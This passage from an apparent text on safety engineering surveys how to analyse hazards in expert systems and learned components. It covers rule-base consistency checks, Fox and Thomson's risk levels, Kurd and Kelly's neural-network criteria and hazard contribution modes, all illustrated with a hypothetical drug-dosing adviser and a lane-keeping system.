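| Allergy | The adviser never recommends a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy | The patient record |

A separate program could test all four requirements without anyone having to agree on the ideal dose. But the requirements apply only to what the adviser recommends, so if the record holds an outdated weight, a recommendation can satisfy every requirement in the table and still be an overdose. Rushby expected precise minimum requirements to be easiest to write for systems that optimise something, because checking that a solution is valid is simpler than checking that it is the best. There is less to check in a diagnostic system, because a diagnosis that is wrong for one patient may be valid for another.

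Developers at the time mostly tested desired competency. In one evaluation of MYCIN, an expert system for treating infections, a panel of experts judged 65 percent of its recommendations correct. The panel also judged recommendations from nine people, ranging from students to faculty members, which were mixed in with MYCIN's. None of the nine scored above 62.5 percent. This was a good result, but the score does not distinguish a slightly inferior antibiotic from a fatal one. Formal evaluations also used few cases. Rushby counted ten for MYCIN and 50 for R1, a system that configured computers for customers' orders. A year after R1 passed its tests, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 percent of them. Rushby concluded that such tests seemed intended to show that a system could work well, not to find out how often it worked badly.

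He made the same point in a workshop paper that year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems: How Bad Can It Get?* (1988). For many systems, he wrote, the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" He added that engineers still disagreed about whether the best techniques for showing that ordinary software works well are also the best for showing that it cannot fail badly.

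Rushby's NASA report also identifies four characteristics that make knowledge-based systems untrustworthy. All four are causes in the terminology used here, and they could serve as prompts in an analysis session:

- **Development by trial and error.** Developers keep adding and changing rules, with no clear statement of what would count as finished.
- **Dependence on recorded knowledge.** People are often unable to describe accurately how they make decisions. A pharmacist might always reduce the dose for frail patients and never think to mention it.
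- **Unpredictable choice of rules.** The inference engine, which is the part of the software that applies the rules, may have several rules it could apply next. Its choice can depend on trivial details, so two nearly identical patients could receive very different recommendations.
- **Unsound reasoning.** Some inference engines take shortcuts to save time, and these can lead to conclusions that do not follow from the rules.

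Rushby recommended looking for the third problem by making small changes to each test case and checking whether the output changed a lot. The dosing team could take a patient whose correct dose is known, change the weight by one kilogram and the kidney result by one point, and investigate any large jump in the dose. Some jumps are intentional, such as the one at the threshold where the dose halves.

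### Faults in the rules

Developers could automate one part of the search, which was to look for faults in the rule base itself. Rushby described several programs for this purpose, including CHECK, which worked with the aerospace company Lockheed's software for building expert systems. These programs look for patterns that suggest a mistake. Four of the main ones can arise with just two dosing rules:

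| Fault | First rule | Second rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | If kidney function is below 30, halve the dose | If kidney function is below 30, give the full dose | The recommendation depends on which rule the software applies |
| Gap | If kidney function is below 30, halve the dose | If kidney function is above 30, give the full dose | A patient at exactly 30 gets no recommendation |
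| Redundancy | If kidney function is below 30, halve the dose | If kidney function is below 30, halve the dose and repeat the blood test | None at first, but a pharmacist who later changes one rule may forget the other |
| Circularity | If the patient is at high risk, reduce the dose | If the patient needs a reduced dose, treat the patient as high-risk | The software can go round in a loop without establishing either conclusion |

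Checking rules two at a time is not enough. Rushby gave an example of a small rule base that contradicts itself even though CHECK and similar tools would find nothing wrong with any pair of its rules. A dosing version needs four rules:

1. If the patient has a severe infection or a weakened immune system, treat the case as urgent.
2. If the patient has a weakened immune system or is over 80, treat the patient as frail.
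3. If the case is urgent, give the full dose.
4. If the patient is frail, do not give the full dose.

For a patient with a weakened immune system, the adviser concludes both that it should recommend the full dose and that it should not. A pairwise check misses this contradiction because the third and fourth rules have different conditions, and neither rule shows that the same patient can meet both.

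Bellman and Walter, whose method Rushby explained, looked at all the relevant rules together. For the dosing adviser, their procedure would collect all the circumstances that lead to a full dose, then all those that lead to the opposite conclusion. If any possible patient fits both, the rules are inconsistent. To find gaps, the procedure combines the circumstances that each rule covers and looks for a possible patient who falls outside them. In one of their examples, the rules for certain cases covered values below 6 and above 6, but not 6 itself. Rushby ran the same example through an automatic theorem prover, which failed to prove that the rules covered everything. When he changed "less than 6" to "6 or less", it completed the proof in a couple of seconds.

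Other tools suggested rules that might be missing. The checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment, made a table of every combination of the conditions in a set of rules and proposed a rule for each combination without one. Such tables grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. TEIRESIAS, a tool for MYCIN, instead looked for patterns in the existing rules. If every rule that mentioned two particular findings also mentioned the patient's age, and a doctor entered a new rule that did not, TEIRESIAS gave the doctor the option of adding it. In the dosing adviser, a similar tool might flag a new rule for heavy patients as the only dosing rule that omits kidney function.

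A system may still give an answer when there is a gap in its rules. Some inference engines use the *closed-world assumption*, which means they treat a statement as false if they cannot deduce it from the rules. In Rushby's example, if you cannot deduce that alligators are vegetarians, you assume they are not. The assumption gives the right answer there, but it makes the dosing adviser treat two drugs as safe to combine if no rule connects them, so a newly licensed drug could pass through without a warning.

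### Why consistent rules can still cause harm

Suppose the dosing team removes every fault of this kind, leaving two rules for a drug:

- If kidney function is below 30, halve the dose.
- If kidney function is 30 or above, give the full dose.

These rules cover every kidney result without contradiction or repetition. But if the drug starts to accumulate once kidney function falls below 50, the adviser will recommend an overdose for every patient between 30 and 50. A checking program cannot detect this error, because the correct threshold is a fact about the drug and is not in the rules.

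John Fox and Richard Thomson of the charity Cancer Research UK argue in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003) that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base to be clinically complete or objectively correct. At best, it captures current scientific and professional opinion, which changes and is sometimes wrong. They also point out that a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still give bad advice, for instance because a patient has an unusual combination of conditions or the hospital lacks some resource. A dosing rule might recommend a drug that is safe only with daily blood tests for a patient on a ward that cannot get results at weekends.

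For this reason, Fox and Thomson combine automated checks with peer review. Reviewers read the knowledge base and try the system on standard cases. The content should be legible to them, and users should have an easy way to report problems.

Rushby also thought that production rules (if–then rules) suit efficient calculation but are hard to scrutinise, much like the low-level code that programmers once wrote by hand. For critical tasks, he wanted developers to create an explicit model of the subject and derive the rules from it. A pharmacist, for example, may find it easier to spot a mistake in a model of how the kidneys clear a drug than in 400 rules about doses. Rushby accepted that human experts often have no explicit model, but noted that they have common sense and that people tolerate some mistakes from them.

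### Liability and misplaced trust

Hyman, Johnston and Spar (1988), in *Knowledge Based and Expert Systems*, considered lawsuits over defects in expert systems inevitable as sales grew. They listed three types of legal defect: manufacturing, design and marketing. For the dosing adviser, a manufacturing defect might be a corrupted rule file in one hospital's copy. A design defect might be a rule base that ignores allergies, and a marketing defect might be a brochure that recommends the adviser for children.

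Hyman and his co-authors advised developers to use preliminary hazard analysis, failure modes and effects analysis, and modification of the system. In a preliminary hazard analysis, engineers make a first attempt at the hazard list before they have a detailed design. The three legal defects are less useful for finding hazards, since an overdose could result from any of them. Hyman and his co-authors also recommended that a developer and a hospital agree in advance on who is responsible for what, and the three defects may help them do so.

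The Council for Science and Society, a British charity that studied the social effects of technology, took a broader view. In 1989 it published *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, by a working party with Margaret Boden as its chair. Hawkins, in *Book reviews*, explains that the working party presented the risks in the guise of a "social critic". They included:

- uncritical acceptance of a system's advice
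- misplaced belief in its wisdom
- threats to civil liberties
- cultural imperialism
- military systems that make decisions without a human in charge

The working party made thirteen recommendations, ranging from education to industry standards and codes of practice. It also observed that computers in general already posed many of the same risks, such as the threat to privacy. Hawkins criticised the report for concentrating on areas such as health, education and law and not discussing the many systems that businesses would use internally.

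Few of these entries could go on the dosing adviser's hazard list unchanged. Uncritical acceptance is a cause that can contribute to any of the four hazards. A threat to civil liberties, such as an insurer obtaining patients' dosing records, is not harm as defined here, so a hospital that wants to consider it needs a broader definition of loss. The entry about autonomous decisions would become relevant if the hospital let the adviser place orders without a clinician.

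A second reviewer of the same report, also in *Book reviews*, explained why people might easily accept bad advice from these systems. Developers design them to seem natural and human, which makes their mistakes more plausible than those of ordinary programs. Some show the user the chain of reasoning behind a result, but the reviewer thought that few users could evaluate it and that it would mainly reinforce the impression that the system was right. For the dosing adviser, the benefit of showing the reasoning probably depends on what the explanation contains. A clinician who knows that a patient's kidneys have failed might notice a line reading "kidney function: 95" but is unlikely to work through a list of eleven rules.

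Rushby mentioned "folk lore" that people seldom use decision aids as aids. They either ignore the aid or rely on it completely, in which case they merely carry out the machine's decision. He offered no data for this, but it agrees with Kroll and Berzins's much later warning about human supervisors. If it is even partly true, a developer should analyse an advisory system at least once as though it acted on its own, before giving any credit for human review.

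In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) worried about catastrophic errors, and even more about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. He proposed two groups of requirements in response. Under *performance*, a system should make good decisions even when its data are poor, recognise what kind of decision the situation calls for, and change its goals as circumstances develop. Under *responsibility*, investigators should be able to find out why a decision led to an error, and a skilled supervisor should be able to override the system where practical.

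Each of these requirements suggests a question for the dosing team. The second is easy to overlook. A clinician might ask the adviser for a dose of a drug that the patient should not receive at all, and a system that can only calculate doses will still give one. Failing to meet Fox's requirement to establish the reasons for errors makes another accident more likely rather than directly endangering the current patient, because the hospital cannot correct a cause it has not found.

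### HAZOP and safety axioms in medicine

During the 1990s, safety engineers brought HAZOP, the guide-word method from the chemical industry, to computer systems. *Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP* (Chudleigh, 1993) presented a case study from a project that two companies ran with the Human Genetics Unit of Britain's Medical Research Council. Developers had a practical reason to learn such methods, because new standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission and the Ministry of Defence were starting to require hazard analysis at several stages of development. Chudleigh cited an evaluation of a semi-automated system for screening cervical smears. For such a system, the guide word "omission" leads quickly to the most dangerous failure, which is not flagging an abnormal sample.

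HAZOP depends on analysts recognising each deviation and its consequences. Hammond and colleagues (1994), who worked on decision support for cancer treatment, proposed a technique for hazards that developers could not foresee. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the technique is based on "safety axioms". A later European project planned to build it into an established method for developing knowledge-based systems, and then to use it in software for managing cancer treatment protocols.

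An invented example can show what a general safety axiom might add to a list. Suppose the dosing adviser contains this one:

> Do not recommend a drug that can damage an organ that is already failing.

A conventional hazard list would need to include every dangerous combination of drug and organ. The axiom covers combinations that nobody on the team considered, if the knowledge base records which organs each drug can damage and the patient's record shows which organs are failing. The team therefore has fewer hazards to foresee but depends more on complete data. The axiom may also be too strict. Many cancer drugs are toxic, and an oncologist may reasonably accept some damage to a patient's heart to treat a tumour. In such cases the software would have to warn the clinician instead of refusing.

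Fox and Subrata Das published a book on AI in hazardous settings, *Safe and Sound*, in 2000. In 2003, Fox and Thomson set out a short protocol for medical software. The protocol combines HAZOP with checks while the software is in use.

### Fox and Thomson's four risk levels

Fox and Thomson adopted a principle from other safety-critical industries, that developers should make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The effort should be in proportion to the danger, so they did not want every developer to follow the same procedure. The most rigorous methods of software engineering, such as the mathematical specifications used in some aerospace and military projects, require scarce skills and can raise costs enough to discourage companies from developing useful products.

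The developer judges the danger by carrying out a limited HAZOP at the start of the project and assigning the application to one of four levels. Fox and Thomson called the levels tentative and offered them only as a basis for discussion.

| Level | Finding of the limited HAZOP | Fox and Thomson's example | Separate safety life cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inappropriate care based on the system's advice could cause significant, avoidable hazards | The system recommends a drug that is unsuitable for the patient | Yes |
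| 2 | The advice should cause no hazards, but the system might neglect a situation that calls for further treatment | The patient already has a separate medical condition | Yes |
| 3 | The system should neither create nor miss a hazardous condition, but it might fail to anticipate a problem that will need managing | The system does not tell other caregivers what somebody has done | Yes |
| 4 | Using or misusing the application has no identifiable consequences for illness or death | None | No |

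The dosing adviser clearly belongs at level 1. A program that advises people on how to stop smoking might be at level 2, because the advice is harmless but the program could overlook a cough that needs investigation. One that schedules routine vaccinations without informing the patient's family doctor might be at level 3. Level 4 is hard to qualify for because it covers misuse as well as normal use. A program that adds up the cost of last month's prescriptions could qualify if nobody uses its figures to decide what to prescribe.

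These levels apply to whole applications rather than single hazards. The dosing adviser is at level 1 because it could recommend an overdose, whatever else is on its list, so the team can't use the scheme to decide whether to work on overdose or interaction first. The levels also indicate little about severity, since they mainly distinguish harmful advice from a failure to notice or anticipate something. A level 2 program that overlooks signs of cancer could do more damage than a level 1 program whose worst advice causes a rash.

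In practice, the most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. For anything at levels 1 to 3, Fox and Thomson propose a *safety life cycle*, a set of safety activities that runs alongside the usual work on quality. It could include four activities:

1. The developer performs a comprehensive HAZOP to find situations that could increase illness or death. Each hazard creates an obligation, which the developer must meet through design and implementation.
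2. Testers show that the system meets every obligation.
3. The application may watch for hazards during use and act to reduce them.
4. The developer prepares a safety case that records the hazards, the design choices and the arguments about safety.

Applications at level 4 do not go through this process, so a team that misses a serious hazard in the first, limited HAZOP might place the application at level 4 and never do the more thorough analysis that would have found it. A developer could reduce this risk by asking somebody outside the project to check every level 4 decision.

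Fox and Thomson say that the safety case should normally describe the method and scope of the HAZOP. It should also list every safety obligation, the design changes that meet it, and the reasons why those changes were necessary or sufficient. One entry for the dosing adviser might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Allergy: a patient is about to receive a drug to which they are allergic |
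| Obligation | The adviser must not recommend a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy |
| Design change | The adviser reads the allergy record first and gives no recommendation if it cannot do so |
| Why it is necessary | The original design ignored allergies |
| Why it is sufficient | It covers recorded allergies only, so the clinician must still ask the patient about others |
| Test | Testers enter patients with known allergies, including some whose allergy record is unavailable |

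The second-last row shows that the design change does not completely remove the hazard. A record with only the first three rows would make the problem look solved. Fox and Thomson want users to be able to open a summary of the safety case from within the application and to get the full version on request. A clinician could then learn that the adviser cannot take unrecorded allergies into account, which is more helpful than a general warning to be careful.

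They also propose measures for hazards that arise after release, when people may misuse a system or use it in unforeseen situations. The developer can limit access to qualified users. The software can keep two logs, one of medical information and decisions and another of its own internal operations, like an aircraft's black box. It can also include "guardian" functions, which flag unusual events and may intervene if a decision looks inappropriate or nobody has acted on a hazard. In the dosing adviser, a guardian could alert the ward when a repeating order continues after the patient's kidney function has fallen. This would address one of the unsafe control actions that STPA identifies.

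### Certification and adoption

Outside medicine, the most ambitious European effort was SAFE-KBS, a project in the European Union's ESPRIT research programme, which CORDIS dates to 1994–1998. The French avionics company Sextant Avionique led it, and the Norwegian certification body Det Norske Veritas handled safety and certification. The partners wanted to open safety-critical markets to knowledge-based systems. They thought earlier research on checking such systems had not been applied systematically to safety because of a "wide cultural difference" between users, developers and certifiers.

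According to CORDIS, the partners chose three applications: nuclear energy production, sea transport and a decision aid for air crews. They planned to analyse the safety of representative functions in each, develop a method and tools to control the risks, and then simulate part of the certification process for the nuclear and air-crew applications. The intended results were a development method, a definition of support tools, and criteria and procedures for certification. The plan did not include certifying a working product.

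*Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2000) describes several results that the project partners presented at a symposium in Oslo in 1999. The central one was a life cycle for developing knowledge-based components, which developers could combine with mathematical methods and certification. It came with a catalogue of design patterns, which were standard solutions intended to increase confidence in a system. Giovanna Dondossola, who worked on the mathematical methods, concluded that no single formal method was best for all the needs of knowledge-based development. Researchers from Det Norske Veritas presented two certification methods that drew on the project's findings.

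Anca Vermesan and a colleague at Det Norske Veritas also deliberately introduced faults into a sample knowledge-based system to see which of several conventional testing techniques would find them. The dosing team could do the same by changing a few thresholds and deleting an interaction rule, then counting how many of the changes its tests detect. Rushby had already pointed out that artificial faults may not resemble natural ones, especially subtle errors from early in a project, though he also reported the counter-argument that tests which catch simple errors often catch subtle ones too. The team would find it much harder to imitate a hazard that none of its members has thought of than to delete a rule.

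In *Certifying KBSs*, O'Hara, Shadbolt and Tennison (2000) considered certification especially difficult for knowledge-based systems because their output is less predictable than that of conventional software. After a long case study, they nevertheless concluded that CommonKADS, an existing method for building such systems, was satisfactory for certification with very little adjustment. SAFE-KBS had also planned to build on CommonKADS. Good records of how developers obtained and organised a system's knowledge would help a certifier, but would not by themselves show that the knowledge was safe to act on in a particular setting.

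Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, argued that the context in which a system is used should influence both its design and the way its developers argue for its safety. An imprecise answer may be good enough for the decision at hand, and occasional errors may be acceptable in a system that supports an operator but not in one that replaces the operator. A certificate for the dosing adviser's rule base would therefore need to state whether a clinician will review each dose, and a hospital that later removed the review would need a new safety argument.

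Vignollet and colleagues noted that no program for verifying knowledge-based systems was widely used, partly because there was little quantitative evidence that such programs worked. To provide some evidence, the researchers tested a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a testing tool on a realistic application with planted faults.

The position was not much better for clinical software in 2003, when Fox and Thomson could find no generally accepted standards of best practice for its developers. They reported that many suppliers appeared to rely on disclaimers for legal protection. Under one disclaimer, the software was supplied "AS IS", with no warranty that it was accurate, complete or fit for any purpose. The lawyers they consulted thought such wording offered limited protection, and Fox and Thomson concluded that a court would almost certainly hold that the supplier owed patients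 a duty of care.

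## Classifying what a learned component contributes to a hazard

The checking programs of the 1980s could search for contradictions and gaps because developers had written the knowledge as rules. A neural network has no such rules and consists instead of many simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection until the outputs come close to the examples. If the learned version of the dosing adviser recommends a dangerous dose, an engineer can print out every weight and still not know what went wrong.

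If a programmer working in ordinary code types 30 where the pharmacist specified 50, a reviewer can find the faulty line, work out which patients it affects and correct it. A single weight in a neural network has no correct value of its own, because it matters only in combination with all the others. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), observed that typical networks scatter their behaviour across the weights in an incomprehensible way, which makes hazards difficult to identify. In later work with Jim Austin, they listed some internal faults, such as a wrong weight, a misplaced connection or an unsuitable number of layers, but a reviewer can't search a network for wrong weights when nobody knows what the right ones would be.

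Safety engineers can instead classify a learned component by its outputs. A clinician, or a vehicle's steering or brakes, acts on those outputs, so anything that goes wrong inside the component can cause harm only through them. Two schemes of this kind, from 2003 and 2020, differ mainly in how they identify dangerous outputs.

### Neural networks as advisers

In 2001, Paulo Lisboa reviewed industrial uses of neural networks in safety-related work for the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Kurd and Kelly, who cite his review, name medicine, process control and defence as typical fields. They add that the networks had only advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. IEC 61508, the basic functional-safety standard, allowed neural networks only at the lowest of its safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable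 a safety function has to be.

In an advisory role, a person such as a clinician reviews the output before it can cause harm. Kurd and Kelly wanted arguments strong enough for what they called highly dependable roles, and they did not think better test results would provide them. For example, some developers combined the outputs of several networks trained in different ways. This reduced errors on test data, but nobody could determine what function each network performed.

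Industry has since moved beyond using AI only for advice. In May 2025, HSE published a survey of AI in the sectors it regulates, covering about 250 cases. According to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, one of the four main areas of use was the control of equipment and process plant, including autonomous vehicles and robots. The survey cannot show how many neural networks control anything dangerous, because it covers AI in general, includes systems still in development and, as Whittaker points out in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, relies on self-reported responses.

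### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

Kurd and Kelly set out their criteria as an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical setting. The strategy is to argue over four criteria, each of which is a goal that needs its own evidence:

| Goal | Evidence that would support it | Example for the learned dosing adviser |
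|---|---|---|
| The network maps inputs to outputs correctly | An analysis of what the neurons and weights do | Engineers trace how kidney function changes the dose inside the network |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Assurance that learning stays within limits from the hazard analysis | Retraining on this year's prescriptions does not spoil doses that were right last year |
| It tolerates faults in its inputs | A means of detecting and suppressing bad inputs, or of keeping the network in a safe state | The adviser rejects a weight of 800 kilograms |
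| It does not create hazardous outputs | Monitors or bounds on the output | A table of maximum doses blocks any higher recommendation |

"Correctly" in the first row means according to the *target function*, the relationship between inputs and outputs that the developers want. The network may cover only part of this function. For instance, the dosing adviser might handle only adults who take fewer than six drugs. Kurd and Kelly considered partial coverage more realistic, provided that the developers can identify and mitigate all the hazards within the part covered.

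Correct mapping is the hardest goal to support with evidence. Kurd and Kelly distinguish two ways to find out what a network does. *Decompositional* analysis assigns meaning to the network's individual neurons and weights. *Pedagogical* analysis treats the network as a closed box and observes how its outputs respond to different inputs. They thought pedagogical analysis would not be enough for this goal. Developers of large networks would find that hard to accept, since most of their evidence comes from testing.

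The goal of predictable behaviour covers networks that keep learning after release. A network can forget old examples as it learns new ones, so it may get a dose wrong that it once got right. One simple solution is to allow learning only during development. The safety argument then stays valid, but the network can no longer adapt when patients or drugs change.

Tolerance of input faults is optional and depends on the application. Kurd and Kelly define a fault as an input outside the specified set, so the criterion would cover a patient's weight entered as 800 kilograms but not a plausible weight recorded before the patient lost 20 kilograms. A network could therefore meet the criterion and still recommend an overdose.

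### From criteria to a development process

The criteria do not tell a developer how to build a network that can meet them. With Austin, Kurd and Kelly proposed a *hybrid* network, which developers can convert into readable rules and back again. Safety engineers can then do much of the hazard analysis on the rules. For the dosing adviser, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Pharmacists write down the dosing rules they know, accepting that some are missing or wrong. The team makes a first attempt at the hazard list.
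2. The team analyses how each rule could lead to a hazard, and adds rules to prevent particular ones.
3. A program converts the rules into a network. Training on past prescriptions then refines the rules and can add new ones.
4. Between rounds of training, engineers extract the current rules and look for hazards. They correct a bad rule by hand or prepare new training data to steer the network away from it.
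5. Before release, the team works out how far each rule may safely change.
6. The network may continue to learn in use, but only within those limits.

Step 4 addresses correct mapping because engineers can read what the network has learned. Steps 5 and 6 address predictability. Developers can also seek certification for a network that covers only part of the target function, an approach the researchers called "partial-but-safe".

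Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, describe one such network in detail. It represents knowledge as fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree ("the temperature is fairly high"), and its safety constraints come from a hazard analysis. Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, had already tried the network and the process on a simulated jet engine. They reported that the controller could adapt as the engine wore out and that it cost less than conventional approaches. The simulation used their own tool, so the results show that developers can follow the process but provide little evidence about real engines.

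The engine work later exposed a weakness in fixed limits. One of the main dangers in a jet engine is *surge*, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can stop the thrust or destroy the engine. Engineers keep a margin between normal operation and the point where surge begins. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues (2009), in *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control*, compare suitable objectives for two situations:

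| | Expected conditions | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Surge margin | 6.6 percent | 1 percent |
| Turbine blade temperature | 813 °C | 1,730 °C |

If the aircraft is about to hit something, the pilot needs as much thrust as possible, and damage to the turbine matters less. A controller that keeps to the ordinary limits could make a collision more likely. Kurd and colleagues therefore concluded that a change in operating conditions can instantly invalidate the limits on a network's behaviour. They also reported that safety engineers find it impractical to work out such limits for controllers with several inputs. The dosing adviser takes many more inputs than a fuel-valve controller, so working out limits for it would probably be impractical too.

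As a remedy, they proposed software that reassesses the risks and resets the limits while the engine is running. This would need a very accurate model of the engine, and they acknowledged that much work remained. Analysts would still need a hazard list, because the outline safety argument takes as context a list of known hazards that is meant to be complete. The "unexpected" conditions it covers are ones that analysts can foresee, such as overheated blades in a well-maintained engine.

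### Hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies a learned component's outputs without inspecting the network. A *hazard contribution mode* is a way in which such an output can lead to a hazardous state of the wider system. Unlike a failure mode, it contributes to a hazard by definition, and the output involved need not be a failure.

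Smith and colleagues describe each output in two ways. It is *expected* if it matches the required behaviour that developers observed while validating the model, and *unexpected* if nobody anticipated it or saw it during validation. It is *accurate* if it is within a set distance of a reference value, and *with error* if it is further away. The reference is the true answer, if known, or, for a system that learns by trial and error, the action that earns the greatest reward.

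Crossing the two distinctions gives four modes. Smith and colleagues illustrate them with road vehicles and an uncrewed aircraft:

- **Expected and accurate:** A lane-keeping system measures its distance from the lane markings. Roadworks have moved the lane, but the training data did not cover old or temporary markings. The system measures the distance to an old line correctly, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane.
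- **Expected with error:** The markings are normal, but small errors from the position of the sensors and the processing of their signals add up. The system places the line farther away than it is, and a steering correction takes the car across it.
- **Unexpected and accurate:** An aircraft has learned by trial and error that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. Another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both to bank right, and the human pilot does so. The learned system banks left, into the other aircraft's path.
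- **Unexpected with error:** A detection system performs well on average in tests. At night, it misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake.

Smith and colleagues distinguish expected from unexpected outputs because the countermeasures differ, although the effects on safety are much the same. Developers can largely prevent the expected failure modes before release through better data, training and tests. For the unexpected ones, they have to rely more on detecting problems during use and recovering from them.

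An output can also change category while the model stays the same. Once somebody reports the missed pedestrian and the developers add similar cases to their tests, the next such miss is no longer unexpected. A team should therefore note which tests it had run when it recorded a failure mode in its hazard log.

### A worked example: distance to the lane marking

To find a component's hazard contribution modes, a team needs three limits on its error. The *accuracy bound* is the largest error that still counts as accurate. The *requirement* is the largest error the specification allows, and a larger error means the component has failed. The *safety threshold* is the largest error the rest of the system can tolerate without entering a hazardous state.

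A hypothetical lane-keeping system estimates the distance to the lane marking. Its accuracy bound is 10 cm and its requirement is 30 cm, but the safety threshold depends on the road. In a wide lane, a car in the middle has 50 cm to spare on each side. Steering and crosswinds can use up 30 cm of this, which leaves 20 cm for errors in the estimate. In a narrow lane, the car has only 38 cm to spare, which leaves 8 cm for errors.

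Suppose the developers have seen errors of 5, 9, 25 and 40 cm during validation, so all four are expected. In each case, the system overestimates the distance to the line.

| Error | Accurate (10 cm)? | Meets the requirement (30 cm)? | Wide lane (threshold 20 cm) | Narrow lane (threshold 8 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| 9 cm | Yes | Yes | Safe | **Unsafe:** expected and accurate |
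| 25 cm | No | Yes | Unsafe: expected with error | Unsafe: expected with error |
| 40 cm | No | No | Unsafe: expected with error | Unsafe: expected with error |

An analysis of component failures would find only the 40 cm error, because only that error breaks the requirement. The 25 cm error is dangerous in both lanes, but a tester working from the specification would pass it. The requirement itself is wrong, since it allows errors of up to 30 cm when the car has room for only 20 cm. Inaccuracy does not always create a hazard, though. A 15 cm error would be safe in the wide lane.

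The 9 cm error is harder to spot because it meets every limit that the developers set for the component. Nothing in the component changes when the car enters the narrow lane. The team could require errors below 8 cm, exclude narrow lanes from the operating context, or make the car slow down. If steering and crosswinds use up only 25 cm at the lower speed, the safety threshold rises to 13 cm and the same error becomes safe.

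These numbers are simpler than most real cases. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a single range of acceptable error may not be enough, and that classification tasks in particular may need more complicated boundaries. A pedestrian detector, for example, either finds a pedestrian or misses one, so the team would have to describe the conditions in which a miss is dangerous.

The choice of reference also affects the classification. Suppose the roadworks have moved the lane by a metre, and the system measures the distance to the old line with an error of 1 cm. The output is accurate relative to the old line, which is how Smith and colleagues classify it, but relative to the new line the error is about a metre and the component has failed. Either classification is defensible, but the choice can change what the team does next. If the team uses the old line, a 1 cm error counts as safe in both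 lanes in the table above.

Accurate but hazardous output therefore covers two problems. The 9 cm error is small but still too large for the road, and a more accurate component would solve it. Measuring the old line perfectly would be just as dangerous, because it is the wrong thing to measure. More accuracy might even increase the danger if it led people to trust the system more.

### Do the 2003 criteria catch accurate but hazardous output?

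Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one that lies outside a specified set or target function. Whether their criteria catch the 9 cm error depends on how somebody has drawn up that set. Suppose it contains every estimate within 30 cm of the true distance, in line with the requirement:

- **Correct mapping:** The estimate is within the range that the developers wanted.
- **Predictable and repeatable behaviour:** The system makes the same 9 cm error every time it sees this road.
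- **Tolerance of input faults:** The camera image is an ordinary one, so there is no fault to tolerate.
- **No hazardous outputs:** The estimate is inside the specified set.

The output passes all four checks, but the car may still cross the line in the narrow lane. Reducing the set to 20 cm would exclude the 25 cm error but not this one. The team needs a limit of 8 cm for narrow lanes, which it can find only by analysing the car and the road.

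The same thing can happen in a hospital that has long underdosed very heavy patients. If the developers use its past prescriptions as the target function, the learned adviser's outputs are correct by definition, and they remain so after retraining because the new prescriptions contain the same mistake. The criteria would reveal the problem only if somebody had added a limit from outside the hospital's records, such as the lowest effective dose for a patient's weight.

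Kurd and Kelly recognised part of this difficulty and wrote that developers might need additional methods to analyse a specification for potential hazards. In the later work with Austin, they reworded the first goal so that the network had to map its inputs *safely* instead of *correctly*, meaning that the developers had dealt with the hazards the mapping could create. This is an improvement, because a network that accurately reproduces a bad target no longer meets the goal. But a team still has to discover that the target is bad, and neither version of the criteria explains how.

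Other definitions leave a similar gap. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) defines a safety-related failure as an erroneous output that can lead to an unsafe action because later processing does not sufficiently compensate for it. This definition fits a misread lane marking well, but it covers the underdosed patients only if "erroneous" means wrong for the patient rather than different from the training data.

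Smith and colleagues keep the safety threshold separate from both accuracy and the requirement, so their definitions do not build in the problem. A team that uses their scheme has to ask where the threshold comes from. Smith and colleagues assume that engineers can define thresholds for the wider system and allocate a suitable share to the learned component, but they leave how to do this outside the scope of their work. If the dosing team took its thresholds from past prescriptions, it would miss the underdosed patients, just as the 2003 criteria do.

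### Applying the modes to the dosing adviser

The modes could give the dosing team entries like these:

| Mode | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | The model recommends what clinicians usually order for very heavy patients, which is too little | Undertreatment |
| Expected with error | Tests show errors of up to 15 percent, but one drug becomes toxic at 10 percent above the right dose | Overdose |
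| Unexpected and accurate | The ward starts using a new drug that slows the clearance of a blood thinner, and the model recommends the blood thinner's usual dose without a warning | Interaction |
| Unexpected with error | For a patient with a very rare combination of conditions, the model recommends ten times the usual dose | Overdose |

The reference in all four rows is what the hospital's clinicians would have ordered, judging by their past practice. The third recommendation is accurate by that standard, even though the new drug has made it dangerous.

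Smith and colleagues suggest evidence for each type of mode. For accurate but hazardous outputs, developers should show that the training and test data include the known conditions that lead to hazards, and that training penalises those conditions. For outputs with error, they should show that the safety thresholds are valid and that training and testing take them into account. For the drug that becomes toxic at 10 percent, an average error across all drugs would be poor evidence, because the average could be very low even if the error for that drug was dangerous.

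Against unexpected outputs, they recommend a thorough definition of the operating environment, sufficient data and realistic validation, followed by protection around the component. A monitor could block an output beyond the safe limits, for example, or the system could compare the component with a second one that works differently. (The faults in data and training that produce these modes are numerous enough to need checklists of their own.)

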